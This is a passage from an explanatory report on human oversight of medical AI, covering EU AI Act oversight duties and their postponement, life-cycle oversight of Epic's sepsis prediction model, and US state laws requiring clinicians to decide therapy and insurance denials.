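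The five abilities in the fourth paragraph apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is sensible, because a stop button would add little to a program that analyses one scan when a doctor asks and then does nothing until the next request. But a provider could use the same words to excuse leaving out an explanation merely because it was expensive to develop. The best answer to that is the third paragraph, which ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context. Under that reading, software that can delay the diagnosis of a brain bleed should face stricter requirements, and the cost to the company should not decide what is proportionate.

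Article 14 requires that the system enable people to remain aware of automation bias. It does not require a provider to show that its users resist it, so VDE's summary overstates the wording when it lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. A warning on the opening screen might arguably be enough, even if radiologists kept accepting false flags at the same rate. A stricter regulator could reply that people who keep making the mistake are not overseeing the system "effectively", as the article's first paragraph requires. That seems the better reading of the article as a whole, but it depends on how authorities and courts interpret "effectively".

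Guidance from the Commission may narrow these questions. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and in 2026 they extended this requirement to the hospital's duties in Article 26. A technical standard is supposed to provide more detailed help.

### The unfinished standard on oversight

EN 18229-1 is a European standard in preparation on logging, transparency and human oversight. Its drafters plan for it to become a harmonised standard. A provider who follows a harmonised standard can be legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

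VDE reported in February 2026 that the standard was still under development. It is meant to cover how oversight fits into risk management, how to build it into a system, which measures the deployer should carry out, and what the instructions should include about the competence of the hospital's overseers. The last topic could be particularly useful, because "necessary competence" in Article 26 might otherwise mean anything from a medical specialty to a half-day course. It is less clear whether the standard will specify how well oversight has to work, as VDE's list of topics does not mention a performance threshold.

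In September, Schnitzer and colleagues described the Act's harmonised standards as still unfinished and at risk of delay. Medical companies may also have to wait for a further set of standards. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, but these are meant to build on the AI Act standards, which do not exist yet.

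### When the duties begin

The delay in the standards is one of the main reasons the oversight duties do not apply yet. National authorities and the system for assessing products were also late. Lawmakers therefore postponed the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

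| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules limiting AI Act duties that product law already matches |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, such as emergency triage tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as the CT software |
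| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement is 16 months for Annex III systems and a year for products. Many systems will have much longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant start date. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption applies to the type and model, regardless of when a particular customer bought its copy.

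If a company sells its CT software to a private clinic in Lyon in June 2028, it could sell the same version to a private clinic in Porto in 2031, and neither the company nor the Porto clinic would have to comply with Articles 13, 14 or 26 for that software. Once the company changed the design significantly, it would have to meet the full requirements. This gives companies some reason to delay redesigning old products, even when a new design would make errors easier to catch.

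The 2030 deadline ends the exemption for systems intended for use by public authorities, whether or not their design has changed. This could matter a great deal in countries where the state runs most hospitals. But public hospitals may not count as "public authorities" in every legal system, and how each country classifies them will determine whether much of Europe's installed medical software ever has to comply.

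Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can assess high-risk AI under a temporary arrangement, subject to certain conditions. The arrangement ends in January 2028, 18 months after the omnibus takes effect and about six months before the duties for products begin. To continue, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act itself by then.

### The dispute over medical devices

These articles may never apply in their present form to medical AI. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed reforming the two EU regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, and one part of the proposal would take most AI-based devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), traces the reform to an evaluation which found that the current rules cause unnecessary costs and administrative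 bottlenecks.

It would do so by moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. The AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product law for products in Section A, but almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B. The Articles on instructions, oversight and deployers are among those that do not. EU lawmakers can write similar requirements into the product law, but until they do, companies have only the product law to follow.

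*The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the Medical Device Regulation currently contains no human oversight requirement. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, notes that device law already requires clear information about a device's purpose, function and limitations, and describes the AI Act's duties as complementary to this. If the reform passed, a radiologist would therefore still receive a manual for the CT software, but she might lose the legal assurance that its maker had designed it for her to monitor, override and stop.

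Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, argues for the move on behalf of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. He says that two overlapping sets of rules add complexity and make it harder to judge an AI system's risks in their clinical context. A company that makes software for detecting cancer in tissue samples, for example, must already prove under device law that it works clinically and must monitor its safety after sale. In his view, a separate AI procedure would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check. He would keep oversight but have lawmakers write the AI Act's requirements into device law, where the notified bodies that know the products would assess compliance.

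The opposing argument is that the two laws deal with different risks. The European Parliament and Council take this view in the omnibus, where they describe the AI Act's requirements as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and addressing problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Critics also warn of a gap between the old rules and the new. Olbrechts accepts that they have a point, because companies and patients could wait years for the replacement requirements, and he urges the Commission to set them quickly.

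The industry's complaint about duplication is persuasive for clinical evidence and documentation. Fimea says that makers of medical AI must already combine the paperwork for both laws in a single technical file. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. The complaint is much weaker for oversight, because device law has no equivalent duty.

Moving the rules could also affect hospitals more than the debate suggests. The omnibus has already transferred machinery to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements and some of the provider's other duties, but not Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the company might still have to build a stop button, but the hospital might no longer have a duty under EU law to assign a trained person to use it. Olbrechts proposes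 to carry over the part of the Act that contains Article 26 too, but he would put the requirements in the device regulation's annex on product safety, an odd place for rules about hospital staff.

For now, medical devices remain in Section A. The Parliament supported moving them in its March 2026 negotiating position on the omnibus, as Olbrechts describes, but the final law did not move them. As a compromise, lawmakers let the Commission limit a particular AI Act duty where product law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. Device law has no oversight duty of its own, so the Commission would struggle to justify limiting Article 14 unless lawmakers first added one.

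The December 2025 proposal is still moving through the legislature separately. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Its public health committee has since adopted a position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

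In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, welcomes progress on the reform but warns that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them. The member states have their own position, and they and the Parliament must agree on one text before anything changes. Hogan Lovells advises manufacturers to keep designing for Article 14 in the meantime. This is prudent because a company that waits for the outcome could have little time to redesign its product before August 2028.

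## What do humans decide at each stage of a system's life?

Much of the oversight of a medical AI system happens before a clinician sees any output. A sepsis alert system, for example, estimates every few minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. Before a nurse sees an alert, other people have decided what counts as sepsis, which patients' records to train the software on, and how high the estimated risk must be to trigger an alert. The nurse can dismiss the alert but can't change those decisions.

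The table below shows how the work is typically divided, from first idea to withdrawal. Job titles vary, and in a small hospital one person may have several of these roles.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | What they can refuse | What goes unnoticed if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and target | Developer's clinical and product leads | How wards miss sepsis now | A target that only records what doctors did | The model predicts treatment or billing, not illness |
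| Data and labels | Data scientists, with clinicians | Patient charts that doctors have reviewed | A data set, a label or an input | An input that gives away the doctor's own suspicion |
| Validation and usability | Developer's test team | Results from new hospitals, simulated shifts | Release | Good accuracy on paper, too many alerts per shift |
| Pre-market assessment | Notified body or FDA | The company's technical file | Approval, or too broad a purpose | Claims that go beyond the test data |
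| Local testing | Hospital's AI or safety committee | A silent run on its own patients | Purchase, or the default threshold | Patients unlike the developer's |
| Bedside use | Nurse and doctor | The patient, the chart, the alert | The alert | A false alert that leads to needless treatment |
| Monitoring for drift | Safety officer, data team | Alert rates and missed cases over time | Continued use without changes | A slow loss of accuracy |
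| Updates | Developer, hospital, sometimes a regulator | Old and new versions side by side | The new version | An improvement on average that harms one group |
| Incidents | Ward staff, then the safety team | Charts and software logs | Closing the case as ordinary human error | The software's part in a late treatment |
| Switching off | A clinical lead with authority | Harm, workload, alternatives | Keeping the tool | Staff who think it is still watching |

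### What the software should predict

Epic Systems, whose health record software more than half of US hospitals use, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Developers of such a model must label each past patient as having had sepsis or not, and decide when it began. This is hard because doctors are often unsure of both at the time. Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

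Both choices caused problems. Hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, so billing codes are a poor guide to who had it. Using the time of treatment as the time of onset can also make late alerts look early. Suppose a patient began to deteriorate at 2 a.m. and a doctor ordered antibiotics at 8. The label would put the onset at 8, so an alert at 7:30 would count as half an hour early, even though it came five and a half hours after the deterioration began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

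The inputs had a related flaw. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the model's poor performance. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

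A clinician on the design team could have objected to the labels, and a data scientist could have removed antibiotics from the inputs, but a hospital could only decline to use the resulting system.

Epic changed the target for version 2, which it released in 2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company developed this version with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines a suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Sepsis-3 is better than billing codes, but it still relies on what doctors do, because researchers infer suspicion from orders for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for infection). A patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection still counts as not having sepsis.

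### What a developer's tests can hide

Developers often summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

Whoever approves the tests has to ask how this accuracy figure was calculated. Tuttle and colleagues studied version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals, over 31,951 hospital stays in which staff could not see the scores, and calculated its accuracy in two ways from the same data. For the per-patient figure, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. They also checked, for each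 hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The per-patient method makes the model look better because it selects scores after the outcome is known. If the software raised an alarm on Monday and the patient developed sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarm would not be counted, even though a nurse had to deal with it. The hourly figure is closer to the nurse's experience, although it depends on the choice of an eight-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues also tested the general version of the model, without tuning it to local patients. Wong and colleagues tested tuned versions at four health systems and found a smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 per patient to 0.75–0.85 per prediction over 12 hours.

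A usability test could expose the problem earlier. The company might have nurses work a simulated shift with the alerts on and check whether they still read the twentieth alert properly.

An outside assessor who examines the company's file before sale may learn little about how well people oversee the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into two kinds of practical checks: controls, which establish that a feature or procedure exists, and tests, which measure how well something performs. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. An assessor who followed them would confirm that a nurse can override the software and that the software keeps an audit trail, but would not measure whether the nurse overrides the right alerts.

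### The 2021 test in Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The software raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis.

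A reviewer who judged every alert correctly would dismiss about 6,100 alerts and treat about 840 patients. Reviewing alerts would not help her find the other 1,709 patients, for whom the software raised none. Ordinary care would presumably have caught many of them, with or without the software. The correct alerts also often added little, since only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

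Epic replied that finding those 183 patients was the model's purpose. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that in live use the model would probably have identified them when staff might have missed them. The company also argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but would probably increase the number of missed patients. It could not reduce that number, because anyone who scored below the old threshold would also score below the new one.

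Singh said the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered the company's definition imprecise and of little clinical use. The main failure therefore came from the choice of target, which nurses could not have fixed by reviewing alerts more carefully.

One hospital's result could be due to chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Results varied enormously between hospitals, so the average is a poor predictor of how well the model will perform at any particular hospital.

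### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital can find out how well the model works there by running it silently, as the Boston hospitals did, and comparing the scores with its patients' outcomes.

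Such a test can change the alert threshold a hospital chooses. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of 227,091 patient encounters, version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems, but the score that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold, while using Michigan's at Emory would have given staff more false alerts.

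Local testing can also reveal patients whom the accuracy figures leave out. In the first hour of care, version 2 gives no reliable score until a blood count result arrives. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no result yet, so the researchers excluded them. A committee that looked only at the AUC of 0.82 would not know that the alert was no help to these patients. If it knew, it could speed up blood tests or tell emergency staff not to wait for the alert.

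Version 2 still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 saves lives.

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Some of those still using version 1 may have good local results, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four systems. Others may have nobody responsible for reconsidering its use.

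### Which errors each layer can see

The three layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe for head CT software also apply to the sepsis alert, except that nurses and doctors at the bedside take the radiologist's place in the real-time layer. People in each layer repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

A nurse is best placed to see that a patient's heart is racing because he has just had physiotherapy, and to dismiss the alert. She can't easily notice the cases the system misses, so someone in the systemic layer has to go through every patient treated for sepsis in the past month and count how many never set off an alert.

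That count could also reveal harm from muting repeat alerts, which many hospitals do for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting then hides the later alert that would have been correct. Each nurse would notice only that there were fewer alerts. Because this result comes from a simulation of the untuned model, a hospital should check the effect on its own version before giving up muting.

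In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses, who oversaw them in real time, reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts there and at 23 other hospitals. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent, partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though there were 35 percent fewer patients.

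The nurses were right about the workload, but neither they nor the researchers could tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become less accurate. They would have had to compare the alerts with diagnoses. Pausing was still reasonable, because the hospital had built its response around bacterial sepsis and many of its new patients had a virus.

Drift can also be too gradual for anyone to complain about. ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the example of Google Flu Trends in its edition of the World Health Organization's guidance on AI. The tool estimated flu levels from internet searches. It was fairly accurate at first but overestimated flu between 2011 and 2013 because people's search habits had changed and nobody had retrained the tool.

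A sepsis alert can distort the records that people use to check it. When an alert appears, a doctor may order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. Under the usual method for Sepsis-3, those orders count as evidence of infection, so if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the false alert is recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 study, but were reassured that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 arrived. However, the hospitals had already been using version 1, so any distortion it caused would have been in the earlier rates too. Having doctors review a sample of charts would be a stronger check.

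Some errors become clear only when people compare results across hospitals. A safety officer who finds that a model has an AUC of 0.63 at her hospital can't tell whether her patients are unusual or the model is poor. A regulator or compliance body could tell by comparing results from 20 hospitals. Academic researchers did most of this comparison for version 1, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

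People in the later layers of oversight can also miss problems. Gaube and colleagues warn that averages can hide clinically important errors, that logs may be incomplete, and that staff may come to treat a bad pattern as normal.

### Updates, incidents and withdrawal

At each update, people make the earlier decisions again, usually with less time. When the four health systems in the 2026 study switched to version 2, they kept version 1 running in the background, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients. A hospital that does this can refuse an update that is better on average but worse for some patients, such as those on a cancer ward.

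If a company must apply for approval every time it retrains a model, it may leave an outdated one in use, but if it can change the model freely, the product in use will soon differ from the one regulators approved. The United States addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022 and on which the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider plans before the first conformity assessment.

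For the sepsis alert, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent records if the new version misses no more cases than the old one in any of five listed patient groups. Extending the alert to children would need a new application. The FDA's reviewers can refuse a vague plan or a weak test in advance, but they will not see each new version before it is used on patients, so the company's test team has to be willing to reject its own update.

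Incidents involving this kind of software can easily go unreported. If a patient gets antibiotics six hours late, her chart shows a delay, and her doctors will probably ask who should have noticed. It may not occur to anyone that the alert should have gone off. The investigator needs the score history, which is one reason the AI Act requires high-risk medical AI to log its operation automatically throughout its lifetime, as Fimea explains.

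Switching a system off requires someone with the authority to do it, at short notice if necessary, and a plan for what happens afterward. Nurses who have worked with a sepsis alert for three years may have stopped screening for sepsis themselves, and on a busy ward they could take the lack of alerts as a sign that no patients have it.

### Official texts that cover the whole life cycle

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the term "human warranty" in its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the first of three such documents listed in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. Under this principle, people supervise an algorithm at set points during its development and use, and patients and clinicians help evaluate it. For a sepsis alert, clinicians would check the labels before training and review missed cases afterwards. The guidance is not binding,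 so a hospital cannot force a developer to honour the warranty.

France has its own version, the *garantie humaine*. David Gruson, who originated the idea, discusses it in an interview, *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*. The idea includes both human intervention in how the AI works and information for patients. Parliament added the principle to the Public Health Code through the 2021 bioethics law. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, a professional who decides to use a medical device with AI must inform the patient and must herself have access to the patient's data and the results. An earlier draft, *Amendement No 1469* (Berta, 2020), also required a traceable record of the algorithm's actions and the data it used. The duties that Le Quotidien du Médecin describes apply mostly at the bedside, so they are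 narrower than Gruson's idea.

Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) drafted a more practical French guide, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, for the national health authority and the data protection regulator. The two bodies were consulting on it until 16 April, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026). The draft has chapters on governance, contracts, local checks, training, human control, updates and uninstallation, and it marks each recommendation as a legal duty, a standard practice, an optional extra or a basic habit. But it covers only what happens after a hospital has chosen its software, so it leaves out choosing the target and labelling the data.

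The principles of good machine learning practice cover those early stages more fully. Regulators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. They include involving experts from several fields throughout a product's life, keeping training and test data separate, and monitoring the product after release. Under one principle, developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together. A company that followed it would calculate the alert's AUC and also test how quickly patients get antibiotics when nurses use the alert. But these are also principles, and they don't set pass marks.

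### Does involving everyone leave nobody responsible?

If ten groups of people oversee one alert, each can assume that another will catch the problem. For example, the developer may expect hospitals to test the model locally, while the hospital trusts the developer's figures and the nurse trusts both. Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems do commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them internally. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in an example from hiring, where two people were formally responsible for overseeing the same system and it was unclear who should do what.

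Their answer is to define roles and accountability more clearly. For the sepsis alert, this would mean naming one decision-maker for each stage, with a question to answer and a point at which she must act. For example, the hospital could specify that Dr Okafor reviews missed sepsis cases on the first Monday of each month, and suspends the alert if it missed more than half. An inspector can check this, and Dr Okafor can't leave it to somebody else, whereas "The hospital monitors the alert" is too vague. Other people can still advise her, and a nurse can still raise the alarm.

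Naming a responsible person is of little use unless that person has the power to act. Staff at Michigan could pause the alert but could not change what Epic had trained it to predict. The people at Epic who could change that were not on the wards. A hospital can partly solve this problem with a contract that requires the company to disclose its labels, supply the logs and answer reports of missed cases within a fixed time. A large hospital group may get such terms, but a small one probably has to accept the standard contract.

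Renner and colleagues take a stricter view, holding the clinician entirely responsible for any act she performs with the help of AI. This makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong at the bedside, but it also makes her responsible for the consequences of choices other people made years earlier. They also point out that in private practice, the person who decides to use the software often uses it too. A doctor working alone could put her own name in every row from local testing to switching off, and nobody else would be there to notice what she had missed.

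## Which health decisions does the law reserve for a clinician?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of the CT software to build it so that a person can overrule it, but does not require that person to be a doctor. Other laws allow only a clinician to make certain decisions, however well the software performs. US states have passed many such laws since 2024, mainly about psychotherapy and insurers' refusals to pay for care.

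In Baum and Laux's terms, a clinician who makes a reserved decision is a gate, because nothing happens until she acts. The law usually places this duty on the therapist or insurer that uses the software rather than on its maker, and it may require little of the software itself. An insurer could therefore comply while using a program that nobody can check, by having a doctor sign off on scores she cannot interpret. A hospital with easily supervised software could still break such a law by letting the software decide.

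### Treatment

The strictest rules on treatment concern mental health. Illinois's 2025 law, House Bill 1806, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), they may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, to communicate therapeutically with clients or to detect their emotions or mental states. They may use it to generate treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A therapist therefore can't let a chatbot hold a session, even if she reads the full transcript afterwards.

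It is sensible to treat radiology and therapy differently because a radiologist can check a flag on a CT scan before anyone acts on it, but in therapy the conversation is the treatment, and it reaches the patient before anyone reviews it. The ban on using software to detect emotions is harder to justify this way, since a therapist could compare the software's output with her own impression of the client. The law also does not apply to physicians, so psychiatrists can use tools that it forbids psychologists to use.

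Nevada prohibits AI systems from providing any service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they clearly tell users that the chatbot is an AI and follow privacy and advertising rules. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a 2026 Maine law that limits licensed mental health professionals to administrative and some supplementary uses of AI and bars them from using it to make treatment decisions. That seems stricter than Illinois's law, which lets a professional approve a plan that software has drafted.

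For medicine in general, Texas has a much looser rule. Under Senate Bill 1188, a practitioner may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if she tells her patients, stays within the scope of her licence, breaks no other law and reviews all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. If software drafts a note that diagnoses pneumonia and proposes an antibiotic, the last condition requires the doctor to review the note. It doesn't require her to reach the diagnosis independently, although ordinary professional standards might.

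An April 2026 Delaware law instead prevents any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, and Oregon reserves nursing titles for humans. Neither law settles how much of the work a licensed person may delegate to AI. From January 2027, Colorado insurers may not cover psychotherapy delivered by AI. Utah, by contrast, is piloting AI systems that autonomously renew certain routine prescriptions, according to Silverboard and colleagues.

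### Why states turned to insurers

Utilization review is an insurer's check of whether care is medically necessary and will be covered. It can happen before treatment (which insurers call prior authorization), during a hospital or nursing home stay, or after the patient has gone home. If a surgeon requests approval for a knee replacement, for example, someone at the insurer compares the patient's records with the insurer's criteria and approves the operation, refuses it or asks for more information. A refusal is formally a decision about payment, but a patient who can't pay for the operation herself will go without it.

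Some studies suggest that prior authorization lowers costs without harming quality, for instance by steering patients to cheaper treatments that work, but it can also delay or deny care that patients need (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026).

In 2025, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states about their use of AI. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12 percent to deny them. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61 percent of doctors said they were concerned that insurers' AI was increasing denials.

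That figure measures worry rather than denials, but a 2024 Senate investigation examined denial rates. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, the care patients get after leaving hospital, more than doubled after the company began using a contractor called naviHealth and its prediction tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool arrived together, the increase could have come from the software, the contractor's staff and policies, or both.

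The federal government had already written rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. Since January 2024, these plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but must base each judgment of medical necessity on the patient's individual circumstances. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. In November 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed also requiring plans to ensure equitable services, whether provided by a human or an automated system. CMS left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

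RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) attributes the state laws partly to that retreat, arguing that states "read the pause as an opening". The retreat can explain at most the 2026 laws, because California enacted its law in September 2024, before CMS made the proposal, and Maryland's legislature already had its bill in January 2025.

### Twelve state laws

The table covers California's law, the four laws from 2025, and the seven from 2026 listed in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

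| Law | Takes effect | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a competent licensed professional decides |
| Texas SB 815 | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 | No automated system may make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
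| Nebraska LB 77 | Approved 4 June 2025 | AI may not be the "sole basis"; a physician or clinical peer decides |
| Arizona HB 2175 | After 30 June 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial, using independent medical judgment |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed professional may deny; AI may not be the sole means |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial |
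| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | AI alone may not decide coverage |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review before a denial |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part before a denial |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person must make or review each downcoding decision |

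Unlike the other laws, Illinois's covers downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed, for example by treating a long consultation as a short one. Downcoding happens after the patient has had the care, and the law requires a person to make or review the decision but doesn't specify a clinician. Indiana has a similar law, in force since July, that Becker's leaves out of its count. It prohibits insurers from downcoding on the basis of AI alone. Silverboard and colleagues note that it also prohibits health care providers from submitting AI-prepared claims that nobody has reviewed.

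These laws differ in wording, and the differences can decide whether an insurer has broken the law. Commentators tend to describe them all as one rule. RISE finds the "same guardrails" everywhere, and the Kansas researchers summarise California's law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of refusing care, though the California text is stronger than that.

### One batch of denials

Suppose an insurer's software reads 60 requests for MRI scans overnight and drafts a denial for each, with reasons. In the morning, a reviewer selects all 60 denials and clicks "approve". This takes her two minutes, and she doesn't open any patient's record.

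| Wording | If she is a nurse | If she is a physician |
|---|---|---|
| "Sole basis" (Nebraska) | Forbidden, with a narrow exception | Probably forbidden, but easy to get around |
| Decision by a competent professional who considers the case (California) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Individual review and independent judgment (Arizona) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Not "wholly or partly" by machine (Texas) | Arguably forbidden | Arguably forbidden |

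**Not solely by AI.** The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The physician in the example looked only at the algorithm's output, so it probably was the sole basis. But if the insurer had her glance at each patient's diagnosis before clicking, it could argue that the denial had a second basis, since the bill sets no minimum for how much that basis must contribute.

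Other parts of the Nebraska law do more to prevent denials in batches. A physician with training or expertise relevant to the service must make each denial of prior authorization, unless the request came from someone who isn't a physician. A clinical peer may deny those requests, so a nurse practitioner might decide on another nurse practitioner's request. The patient's own provider can also ask to discuss a denial with the person responsible for it, and a reviewer who never opened the record will have little to contribute. Insurers may not reward or penalise reviewers for the number of denials they issue, which removes one reason to issue 60 at a time.

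*California SB 1120* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A reviewer who opened no records can't have met this requirement. The law doesn't exclude nurses, who might be competent to judge some requests, but they would have to review the same information. Washington's law lists almost the same things for the reviewer to consider.

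In California, an insurer's letter refusing a doctor's request must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't stop the reviewer from reading the software's draft first. A regulator would find it much harder to prove a violation if the physician had opened each record for 20 seconds with the draft denial beside it.

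The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity, so the director can't approve denials in batches and a nurse can't do the review instead. The director must also use "independent medical judgment", so a recommendation from any other source, human or software, can't be the only ground for a denial.

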